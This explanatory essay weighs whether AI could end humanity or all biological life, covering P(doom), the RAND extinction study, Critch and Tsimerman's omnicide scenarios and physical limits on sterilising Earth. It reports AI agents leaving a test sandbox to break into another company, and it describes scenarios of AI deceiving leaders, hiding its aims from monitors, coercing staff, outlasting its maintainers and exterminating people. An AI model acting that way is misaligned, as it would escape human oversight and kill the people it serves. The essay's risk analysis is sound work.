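# Whether AI could end biological life: the arguments, the evolutionary view and the probability estimates

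## What does it mean to say that AI could end biological life?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that advanced AI systems could one day destroy every living thing on Earth, including people, forests and even the bacteria in deep rock. Most participants in the wider debate about the dangers of AI worry about a narrower event, the extinction of humanity. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported a typical warning from people in the AI industry, that AI could kill "the entire human species". Other writers see AI as a product or continuation of biological evolution, and some of them conclude that it poses little threat to life. Biological life here means carbon-based, cellular organisms and their descendants, from microbes to humans, and excludes software and machines.

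The worry starts from superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, from scientific research to planning and persuasion. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on how far natural selection can explain the development of AI, argues that it would be foolish to assume that nothing could surpass the human brain, since the brain is a product of evolution with tight limits on its computing power, speed and memory.

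Intelligence alone would not make such a system dangerous. The usual fear is that it would be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue goals its makers and users did not intend. A misaligned AI need not be malicious. Origo's *Áram nélkül, éhezve, káoszban* (2026), a Hungarian news article on six ways a superintelligence might destroy humanity, includes the case of a system that misunderstands what people want. AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence can also be misaligned. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment found a way onto the internet and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to.

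### Four different outcomes

People who talk about AI "ending everything" may have any of these in mind:

- AI takes control from humans. People may go on living, perhaps comfortably, but they no longer decide what happens to the world.
- All humans die. Other species carry on, as they did before humans existed.
- All complex life dies. Animals, plants and fungi disappear, while microbes survive in the sea, the soil and the rock.
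- All life dies. This is sterilisation, the death of every organism on Earth, including microbes deep underground.

Researchers also often use the term "existential catastrophe", which covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. If machines ruled forever over a powerless humanity, that could be an existential catastrophe even if they killed no one.

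The popular term P(doom), an informal name for someone's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, blurs these outcomes further. It began as shorthand among AI researchers and members of the rationalist community, an online movement interested in reasoning and AI risk, and reached the newspapers in 2023. Origo defines it as the estimated probability that very advanced AI leads to human extinction or to humans losing control over the world. This definition doesn't mention other species. Two people could also give the same figure under it while one expects everybody to die and the other expects everybody to live under machine rule. People often don't state the deadline for their figure, or whether it assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence.

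### The claim as a chain of probabilities

The claim about all life becomes easier to examine as a product of three factors:

P(all life ends) = P(AI gains the power) × P(all humans die, given that) × P(all other life dies, given both)

P stands for probability, a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). "Given" marks a conditional probability, the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. "Gains the power" means that AI systems, acting alone or on behalf of a group of people, become able to kill every human. The other two factors include only deaths that AI causes, so deaths from an asteroid do not count.

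A biologist asked how likely it is that every microbe on Earth will die this century would presumably call it absurdly unlikely. It may not be as unlikely in a world where machines have already killed eight billion people and have the planet to themselves, and the formula uses the probability under those conditions. The formula still works if humans don't die before everything else. For example, if machines poisoned the air, many animals might die before the last people in sealed shelters did.

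An upper bound follows directly. The probability that AI gains the power, times the probability that all humans then die, is the probability that AI kills all humans. Multiplying that by another number no greater than 1 cannot make it larger. So:

P(AI ends all life) ≤ P(AI kills all humans)

The two are equal only if AI's killing of all humans would make the death of everything else certain (or if both are zero). If the death of everything else had even odds at that point, the probability for all life would be exactly half the probability for humans, whatever that is. There is a shorter route to the same result: humans are organisms, so anything that kills every organism kills every human. (A self-sufficient colony on another planet would break the rule for life on Earth, but nobody has one.)

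The same reasoning applies to existential catastrophe, which includes human extinction and is therefore at least as probable. A P(doom) that includes loss of control covers far more than the end of life on Earth, so it is a mistake to read it as the probability that life ends.

A proof that some humans would survive anything an AI could do would also prove that biological life would survive, but a proof that bacteria would survive would not lower the risk to humans.

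### Could, would and probably will

"AI could end life" is the weakest of three claims that sound alike. It asserts only a possibility, meaning that no factor in the chain is zero. Vermeer asked this kind of question about human extinction in the 2025 article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, whose subtitle says that it "wouldn't be that easy". Origo's six scenarios, which include engineered disease, crippled infrastructure and disrupted food and water supplies, are also claims about what could happen. Brown reports the industry's warning that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade". This too asserts only a possibility, although the date makes it sound like a forecast.

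An AI that could end biological life would not necessarily do so. Humans could kill every elephant and so far have not. Anyone who argues that AI would end life has to give a reason: a goal that the killing serves, a side effect that the system has no reason to avoid, or some process that favours destructive systems over harmless ones.

"Probably will" is a much stronger claim still, because it means that the whole product exceeds one half. This requires every factor to exceed one half, but that alone is not enough. Three illustrative factors of 0.7 multiply to 0.343, so a person can think each step is more likely than not and still expect life to survive.

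### Natural selection and the meaning of "life"

Both sides of the debate appeal to natural selection. Some of those who fear that AI could end life expect AI systems to start evolving, while their opponents point out that evolution produced the humans who make AI. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of natural selection in 1970 as three conditions: individuals vary, they pass their variations on at least partly to their offspring, and the variations affect how many offspring they leave. Wherever all three hold, the traits that help their bearers multiply become more common.

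Natural selection can happen in a lawn. Some dandelions flower on tall stems and some close to the ground, and their seedlings tend to grow the same way. The mower cuts the tall ones before they set seed. After some years most of the dandelions are low ones, although nobody wanted this outcome and the gardener wanted no dandelions at all.

Lewontin's conditions do not require genes or cells, so software could in principle meet them. *The Selfish Machine* places cases of natural selection on a range from clear to marginal. It puts computer viruses towards the marginal end because, although the most infectious ones survive, they often do not mutate, and an intelligent designer has crafted them.

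If software can evolve, some people may want to call it alive. *AI is life*, a web note on an essay by the astrobiologist Sara Walker, quotes her remark that the boundary between life and technology "is becoming blurry". Walker observes that people needed the microscope to discover bacteria, yet they almost never consider technologies themselves to be life. If machines replaced every organism on Earth, a reader who does consider them life could say that life had changed its form, while under the carbon-based definition life would have ended. Because people could disagree about this even if they agreed on every physical fact, there is good reason to define "life" before arguing about the probability.

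Biological vocabulary can bring in other assumptions too. *Darwin in the machine* (Nugen, 2025) examines how evolutionary analogies in AI research encourage people to picture AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals, and sometimes as a non-human species under the same pressures as organisms. The two sides dispute, among other things, whether an AI system is such an individual or species, so calling it a species assumes the answer.

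### From Butler to the 2023 statement

People began describing machines in evolutionary terms soon after Darwin published his theory. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter under the pseudonym "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who later became a well-known novelist. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, Butler obtained *On the Origin of Species* soon after reaching New Zealand, and in late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue for and against Darwin's theory in the same paper.

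In the letter, Butler described a new kingdom of "mechanical life" that had grown up alongside animals and plants. He suggested that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes organisms. He thought that humans were building their own successors and that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". But he did not predict extinction. He thought humans would become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off for it. Of the four outcomes, he predicted loss of control but none of the worse ones.

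Butler expected machines to treat humans kindly because they needed people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. They would suffer as badly from the loss of humanity as humans would from the loss of all other animals. But he saw that this protection might not last. He wrote that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, and that human interests pushed in that direction. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. Osborne records in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* that the piece went into Butler's novel *Erewhon* in 1872, and that Darwin took offence.

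In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said he expected thinking machines to take control at some stage, in the way *Erewhon* describes. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. A machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and by then the fear had shifted from loss of control to human extinction.

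The idea reached a mass audience on 30 May 2023 with the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It says that "[m]itigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed when the Center issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement does not specify whose extinction, but in the press release the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, speaks of a threat to "human existence". The signatories did not endorse a probability or any claim about other species.

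Public warnings have since become blunter, but they are still about humans rather than all biological life. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest and said, as Origo reports, that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

### The two views

The argument that AI could end all life starts from the observation that humans dominate stronger and faster animals through intelligence, above all collective intelligence. A superintelligence would have the same kind of advantage over humans. If it were misaligned, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and it could use the planet for its own purposes. Organisms need liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures, and most of the larger ones need oxygen. Machines can in principle do without these conditions, so an AI that remade the Earth for machines might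 kill everything on it without aiming to. Some authors add that AI systems may themselves come under natural selection, in which case those that spread fastest would win out, whatever their makers intended. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* describes a recent exchange over a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which three biologists and AI scholars warn of such "Evolvable AI".

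Writers on the other side start from AI's origins. A professor of religion at Columbia University, quoted in Slashdot's *Could AI and Tech Advancements Bring a New Era of Evolution?*, calls AI "the latest extension of the emergent process through which life takes ever more diverse" forms, and holds that people and their technology can no longer exist apart. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* compares AI with earlier innovations in the history of life, but warns that humans may bring their own desire to dominate into their partnership with machines. *A World of Views* (2014) describes a coming "post-biological" stage in which technology shapes living structures more than natural evolution does, and adds that those structures need not disappear. Boudry belongs to this side for a different reason. He answers the question in his title with "nothing much",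 because he doubts that AI systems have the drives that the frightening scenarios require.

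## Could AI kill every human?

An AI that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 80 million people alive, roughly the population of Germany. Killing everyone would be far harder than causing the worst disaster in history. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether an AI could do it. Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician.

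They tried to refute their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They thought humans were too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out for AI to kill everyone. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failed attempts could not prove it, because another scenario might still work.

The team asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. The collapse of civilisation did not count as success unless everyone died. They doubted that forecasts of the risk were much use to policymakers and looked instead for ways an AI could do it. They examined how an AI might exploit three threats that people already regard as dangers to the species: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

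### The last survivors

A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack would have to kill all but one in every two million people to reduce a population of 8 billion to 4,000.

Making the disease deadlier does not solve the problem, because a disease kills only the people it reaches:

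survivors = population × (1 − share reached × share of those reached who die)

If the disease kills everyone who catches it, but one person in ten thousand never catches it, the number of survivors is 8 billion × (1 − 0.9999 × 1), which is again 800,000.

The people the disease missed would not be a random sample either, because whole communities would shut themselves off as the news spread, and the most remote would already be largely isolated. The attacker would then need a second campaign, against people who were hiding. By that time the workers who run the power stations and data centres would be dead or dying. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article, quotes RAND's report as saying that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

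Humanity could survive the attack and still die out later. The RAND report points out that a small population without a working society would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, even if it were large enough to recover.

### Nuclear war, disease and heat

The team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill every human, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit them all. Even fires in the most fuel-dense areas would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

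They also looked at how an AI might cause a launch. A government could build AI into its decision-making, an AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical signals, or it could seize control of the weapons systems. Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports RAND's view that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing a nuclear strike "at present", and that this could change if governments bring AI models into the chain of decisions. The point about survivors would hold even if all of those safeguards failed.

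The *Lancet* Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health is less reassuring than RAND about nuclear war. It examined 17 threats and found that two, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, have "extinction potential" this century, as Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports. An accompanying editorial calls the likelihood of both low. The commission stresses that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region, including those far from the fighting. But a famine can affect every region without killing everyone, so this does not by itself overturn RAND's conclusion.

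RAND was less sure about disease. Vermeer wrote that a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100 per cent lethality, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. Isolated communities remained the main obstacle to extinction. The team could not determine whether pathogens were likely to cause it, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility".

The most troubling result came from climate change. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would leave humans nowhere to live. Distance, which protects people from infection and bombs, would not protect them from a change to the whole atmosphere.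 The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible disproof of the team's hypothesis.

This is an odd falsification, though, because the paper also describes it as "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in causing the heating. Humans could in principle do this without AI. An AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide its purpose and effects from everyone who monitors them.

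### The four requirements

From these scenarios, the team identified four things an AI would need to kill everyone. It would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and not noticing what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer says an AI lacking any of them would fail, but he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

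RAND set aside the question of whether an AI would want to kill everyone, but its list of conditions for success includes that motive alongside three abilities.

An AI also seems to have less need to outlast its human maintainers if it uses heating rather than disease. After spreading a pathogen, it would have to hunt down the survivors, but greenhouse gases would go on heating the planet even if every computer stopped. The report's separate list of minimum requirements for the heating scenario, as The Sociable gives it, includes large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of human extinction, but not the ability to survive without humans.

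People in the industry now discuss control over physical systems more concretely than the other requirements. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet through a network of infected computers. The Los Angeles Times notes that such attacks could reach electrical grids, water systems and banks, and could kill people without ending humanity. It adds that some experts find a takeover of the whole internet far-fetched.

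### Five kinds of omnicide

RAND's three scenarios all involve an attacker with a plan. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers a wider range of scenarios. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, wrote it for people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask, "But how?" They define omnicide as an event that kills all or almost all humans.

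They sort scenarios by asking whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who did. An intention to kill only some people counts, if nearly everyone dies as a result. This gives five classes, and a scenario that fits more than one goes into the earliest. The authors tell a story for each:

- Nobody intends to kill. Robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and then most of politics. Solar panels for machines earn more than crops, so farmland disappears, while pollution that harms only humans rises. Most of the remaining people starve.
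- A state intends to kill. Rival countries give millions of armed drones automatic rules for retaliation. One border violation provokes a larger one, and leaders who try to stop the escalation look weak.
- An institution intends to kill. Robotics companies grow strong enough to fight governments. One of them releases a deadly pathogen, keeps the vaccine for its own staff and tries to use it as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails.
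- Individuals intend to kill. Small groups that want humanity dead rehearse an attack with their AI systems in a realistic simulated world until they have removed the flaws, then carry it out.
- An AI intends to kill. A social media system that has acquired a human-like drive to survive obtains a copy of a more capable AI by bribing and frightening an employee. Humans who side with the two systems win a world war for them. The systems keep the survivors comfortable until robots can run the economy alone, and then exterminate them.

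The five classes cover every possible case only because Critch and Tsimerman define them by whether anyone meant to kill, so the list's completeness is no evidence that any item on it is likely. They present the stories as possibilities that people can prevent, and they leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates.

Part of the apparent disagreement with RAND arises because two of the stories leave survivors. The drone war ends with almost all humans dead, and the company's pathogen kills most of them, so Vermeer could accept both stories and keep his hypothesis. Only the story in which an AI intends to kill clearly leaves no survivors.

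The RAND report and the story about the robot economy disagree about whether extinction requires intent. The report says extinction by its three routes would be implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". In the story, nobody seeks it, and humans die out because of the price of land. The machines meet RAND's other requirements without any plot. People have handed them the physical systems, they maintain themselves, and they have nothing to hide because what they do is legal.

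RAND's conclusion does not rule this story out, because the team examined only sudden or covert attacks with known means. People can survive a pandemic in a remote valley, but a machine economy that kept growing might eventually build there. However, Critch and Tsimerman do not explain how the last people would die. Those who grow their own food and buy nothing could live through the collapse of commercial farming unless machines also took their land. Critch and Tsimerman also provide nothing like RAND's counts of warheads and tonnes of gas, so critics have less to check.

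### Combined and unknown methods

A month after the RAND report appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The reply argues that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three methods that humans already know. RAND's team had in effect tried to predict the plans of something far cleverer than themselves.

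An AI could combine methods. The RAND report notes that a pathogen would not have to be so lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people had survived. This would work much better if the attacker could find the survivors and aim at them. Otherwise many of the same people would escape both attacks, because the remoteness that protects an island village from infection also makes it an unlikely target for a missile. If two attacks each spared one person in ten thousand at random, about 80 people in the world would survive both, but this overlap would make the number higher.

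Unknown methods are harder to argue about. Readers who commented on the Observatory's reply asked for one concrete example, arguing that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told reporters that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and called them science fiction.

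A beginner playing a chess program can be sure of losing without knowing how. This is a fair reason to take unknown methods seriously, but chess programs have won millions of games, and no AI has a record of wiping out species. Skill also has limits in chess, since a king and a single bishop cannot checkmate a lone king, however good the player. The dispute is over whether humanity is so widely scattered that no AI could kill everyone, however intelligent it was. Nobody can test an unspecified method, and the Observatory admits that calculation can do little to prove or disprove its scenario. The chance of an unknown method is a good reason not to put the probability at zero, but it doesn't support any particular higher figure.

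The same reply contains a better argument, which doesn't depend on an unknown weapon. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory; they use enough force to make the rest give up. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might likewise take control through a mixture of force, propaganda and paid helpers. Any killing could come later, by any means and over any length of time.

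This addresses RAND's main objection. Isolated communities outlast an attack because the attacker runs out of time, power or helpers, and an AI that ruled the planet would have enough of all three. One commenter objected that the argument changes the question, since RAND had asked only about techniques for causing extinction. The argument does shift the difficulty. The AI must first win control of the whole world, which no conqueror has done, and then have a reason to kill people who can no longer resist it.

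### A laboratory test

Researchers can't test most steps in these scenarios by experiment, but they can measure whether AI helps people with biological work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the leading language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

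The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps before failing. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

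The main result rests on only nine successes, so it is compatible with AI users succeeding anywhere from about a quarter as often as the others to more than two and a half times as often. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the data from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, though the analysis gave about an 85 per cent probability of some benefit.

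This is decent evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the scenarios that worry RAND. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had only eight weeks and no human help. The trial did not cover trained scientists, teams or robots under AI control, and companies have since released more capable models. Making a virus in a laboratory is also far from causing a pandemic that reaches every human. Some people do seek more dangerous help. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, though the same research might have led to better vaccines.

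### Which species would be left?

Most of these routes threaten humans far more than other species. A pathogen made to kill people might infect some closely related species, but it would not infect plants, microbes or most animals. Many wild species would benefit if farms and cities disappeared.

Nuclear war would do wider damage, because smoke and cold would harm forests and wildlife as well as crops. But if Vermeer is right that it would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, much of life should survive, as the ancestors of today's birds and mammals survived that impact. Extreme heating would be worse for other species, because it would change conditions everywhere for centuries. RAND estimated how much gas would make the planet uninhabitable for humans, but many microbes tolerate far more heat than humans do.

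The robot economy would take land from wildlife as well as from farmers, but its pollution is of a kind that poisons humans, and other organisms might tolerate it. Only one of Critch and Tsimerman's five stories, the one about an AI that intends to kill, has machines destroy other life too. In that story, the machines harvest "the organic biosphere, including humans", as fuel and building material for new machines. They describe this ending in one sentence and do not explain how machines would do it.

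## Could all other life on Earth be destroyed too?

Sterilising the Earth would be far harder than killing every human, because microbes live in places and at temperatures that no animal could survive. In Critch and Tsimerman's last story, machines harvest the biosphere for fuel and material. They could take every forest and fish and still leave bacteria alive kilometres down in the rock.

### The hardiest organisms

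*Methanopyrus kandleri*, a single-celled methane producer from hot vents on the sea floor, can grow at 122 °C, the highest known growth temperature of any organism. *Cell proliferation at 122°C and isotopically heavy CH4 production* reports this record, which researchers reached by growing the microbe under high pressure to keep water liquid well above its ordinary boiling point. Some microbes can survive slightly more heat than they can grow in, up to 130 °C according to *Living at the Extremes*, a review of the limits of life.

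Scientists have raised the known upper temperature limit for life several times in the past 50 years, but they probably can't raise it much further. *The Adaptability of Life on Earth and the Diversity of Planetary Habitats* points out that DNA falls apart in water above about 150 °C. A 2025 review, *Biotechnological Potential of Extremophiles*, still gives 122 °C as the limit for active life.

Microbes also live in hot places underground. *Rapid metabolism fosters microbial survival in the deep, hot subseafloor biosphere* reports active microbes at up to about 120 °C in the sediment of the Nankai Trough, off Japan. The cells seem to spend most of their energy repairing heat damage. The Nankai sediment is unusually hot for its depth. Elsewhere, according to *Marine Subsurface Microbial Community Shifts Across a Hydrothermal Gradient*, temperatures do not approach 100 °C until about 4 kilometres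 below the sea floor, so heat alone would not prevent microbes from living throughout several kilometres of sediment and rock.

Past mass extinctions came nowhere near destroying life in these refuges. The asteroid impact of 66 million years ago, which probably wiped out the dinosaurs, killed about 75 per cent of species. Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb note in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (2017) that the only land animals heavier than 25 kilograms to survive were a few cold-blooded species. But about 90 per cent of bony fish species survived, and deep-ocean creatures were hardly affected.

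Life on Earth has lasted for perhaps four billion years, but that is weaker evidence of its toughness than it seems, because nobody would be around to study the record on a planet where life had died out.

Sloan and colleagues have a better argument, based on physics. They looked for the disaster in space that could most easily wipe out the tardigrade, a tiny eight-legged animal that can survive 150 °C for a few minutes. Darkness wouldn't, because life around deep-sea vents doesn't depend on sunlight. Stripping away the atmosphere would take much more energy than boiling the sea, and any radiation strong enough to kill tardigrades on the sea floor would boil the water above them first.

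The remaining threat is heat. To heat the Earth enough to kill all life, a supernova would have to explode within about a thirtieth of the distance to the nearest star other than the Sun. Only 19 known asteroids and a few dwarf planets are heavy enough to produce that much heat by hitting the Earth, and the team expected such an impact at most about once every 100 trillion years.

Those odds are a poor guide to the danger from AI, because an asteroid strikes once and at random, while machines could in principle keep heating the planet for centuries. The team's estimate of the energy needed is more useful here than its estimate of the risk.

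### How much heat would it take?

The energy needed to warm the oceans by 100 °C is their mass, times the energy that warms a kilogram of water by one degree, times the rise in temperature:

1.35 × 10²¹ kg × 4,184 J per kg per °C × 100 °C ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules. At that rate, humanity would need about 930,000 years to supply the heat.

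Even this would not quite sterilise the sea, because most of the ocean is near 4 °C and would end up at about 104 °C, a temperature at which *Methanopyrus kandleri* can still grow. Turning all the water to steam would take several times more energy.

The total energy is also misleading, because heat escapes to space. The Earth is like a bath with the plug out, which a slow trickle won't fill even in a million years. How hot the Earth gets therefore depends on power, the energy supplied per second.

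Humans use energy at an average rate of about 19 terawatts (a terawatt is a million million watts). Above the atmosphere, full sunlight delivers 1,360 watts per square metre. Averaged over the whole globe, day and night, that is 340 watts per square metre, of which the planet reflects about 30 per cent. Earth absorbs the remaining 238 watts per square metre, a total of about 121,000 terawatts, or roughly 6,400 times human energy use.

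Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula for the temperature of a planet whose inhabitants add their own heat to the sunlight:

T = T₀ × (1 + added heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^¼

T₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin or about 15 °C. The fourth root appears because a warmer surface radiates much more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Starting from 19 terawatts, the formula gives these results:

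| Doublings of power | Multiple of present power | Added heat ÷ absorbed sunlight | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00016 | 15 °C |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.16 | 26 °C |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.64 | 53 °C |
| 13 | 8,192 | 1.28 | 81 °C |
| 14 | 16,384 | 2.57 | 123 °C |

Fourteen doublings would therefore heat the surface to just above the highest temperature at which any organism is known to grow. World energy supply grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would double every 41 years and complete fourteen doublings in about 575 years. Even at that power, with none of the heat escaping, warming the whole ocean by 100 °C would take nearly 60 years.

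Much smaller increases would devastate complex life. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of about 6 °C could collapse biodiversity worldwide. Nine doublings would produce almost that much warming.

### The assumptions behind the calculation

The calculation assumes that the power comes from a store such as nuclear fuel, that all of it ends up as heat, and that the planet has a single temperature. It also holds the planet's reflectivity and greenhouse effect fixed, which overstates the power needed, because warmer air holds more water vapour, a strong greenhouse gas. Balbi and Lingam put the start of a "moist greenhouse", in which a planet can lose much of its water, near 330 kelvin (57 °C), and twelve doublings would heat the planet almost to that temperature. If machines also released the industrial gases from RAND's climate scenario, they would need even less power, because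 the Sun would supply more of the heat.

Using a single average temperature makes sterilisation look easier than it is, because the poles and the deep sea would reach the limit later. Heat from the surface would also take something like ten thousand years or more to warm rock a kilometre down, so microbes there could long outlive everything on the surface. But rock gets hotter with depth, so if the surface stayed above the limit for long enough, everything beneath it would pass the limit too.

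Several things could stop the growth first, including a lack of fuel. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gives an estimate of the world's coal that includes undiscovered deposits, and all of it would supply the final level of power for less than a month. The machines would need nuclear energy, probably fusion, on a scale far beyond any existing industry. They would also have to keep working while cooling became harder every decade.

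Balbi and Lingam describe other ways a growing civilisation could avoid overheating its planet. It could stop growing, shade the planet, or move its energy use into space, where the heat would not harm Earth.

AI's part in present energy use is small. Data centres used about 788 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. That is an average of 0.09 terawatts, and AI is only one of their uses. The same article mentions growth of around 25 per cent a year. At that rate, data centres alone would reach the fourteen-doubling mark in under 70 years. This is a good reason not to extrapolate a construction boom for 70 years, but it also shows that the huge starting gap would matter little if such fast growth continued.

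### Covering the planet, or taking it apart

Machines could grow on sunlight instead of nuclear fuel, but only up to a limit. If they covered the whole planet, including the oceans, with perfectly black and perfectly efficient solar panels, they would collect about 9,000 times the power humans use now. The Earth already absorbs most of this sunlight, so the extra heating would come only from the light it now reflects. Balbi and Lingam's equations then give an average temperature of about 42 °C, which is an overestimate for panels on the ground because they could not catch the light that clouds reflect.

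Many microbes would live easily at 42 °C. Plants and algae would die from lack of light rather than heat, and the animals that depend on them would starve before they ran out of oxygen. Freitas calculates that burning the entire biosphere would use up only about 0.5 per cent of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Microbes that live on chemicals from rock would survive.

Machines could do terrible damage by covering only part of the planet. Panels over all the land but none of the sea would take the habitat of every land animal and, by the same crude estimate, warm the planet by up to about 9 °C. Harvesting living matter slowly would be less destructive, because plants grow back. Freitas estimates that machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass every year to outpace its recovery.

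Taking the Earth apart for material would leave no refuge for life. The energy needed to pull a uniform sphere apart against its own gravity is 3GM² ÷ 5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. For the Earth this is about 2.2 × 10³² joules, roughly 400,000 times the energy needed to warm the oceans by 100 °C.

Dismantling the Earth would take about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in 40 million years, or as the Sun emits in a week. That breaks no law of physics, but doing it quickly would first require surrounding much of the Sun with collectors, which nobody knows how to build. A machine civilisation that could build them could also mine asteroids, whose gravity is much weaker.

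### Machines that eat the biosphere

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the "gray goo" problem. Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, called it global ecophagy, the eating of the environment, and calculated how fast it could happen.

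His simplest plausible machine has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, one such machine and its copies could use up the carbon in all the world's living matter in just over two hours. Machines spreading on the wind from a single place would take about 30 days to cover the globe, but machines released at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cover it in six hours. A shortage of sulphur might slow the copying by a factor of up to 41.

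Heat imposes a stricter limit. Breaking molecules apart and building machines out of them would release, on Freitas's main assumption, about 100 million joules for each kilogram of new machine. If the machines worked too fast, they would boil or burn the living matter they needed as material. Keeping the extra warming to about 4 °C would mean taking about 20 months. Even if the surface reached 100 °C, the last round of copying alone would take about 12 days. Machines a thousand times more efficient could finish that round in about a quarter of an hour, but Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

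He meant these figures to be reassuring, since people who watched for unusual heat would have time to respond. But if an AI had already killed all humans, nobody would be watching. The heat limit would determine how long the machines took, but they could still finish.

The nanomachines would probably miss the microbes deep underground. Living matter supplies both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock has little of either. The rock's natural radioactivity gives less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, and the nanomachine designs that Freitas considered need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. The machines might use the same scarce chemical energy as the microbes, but they could not grow rapidly on it.

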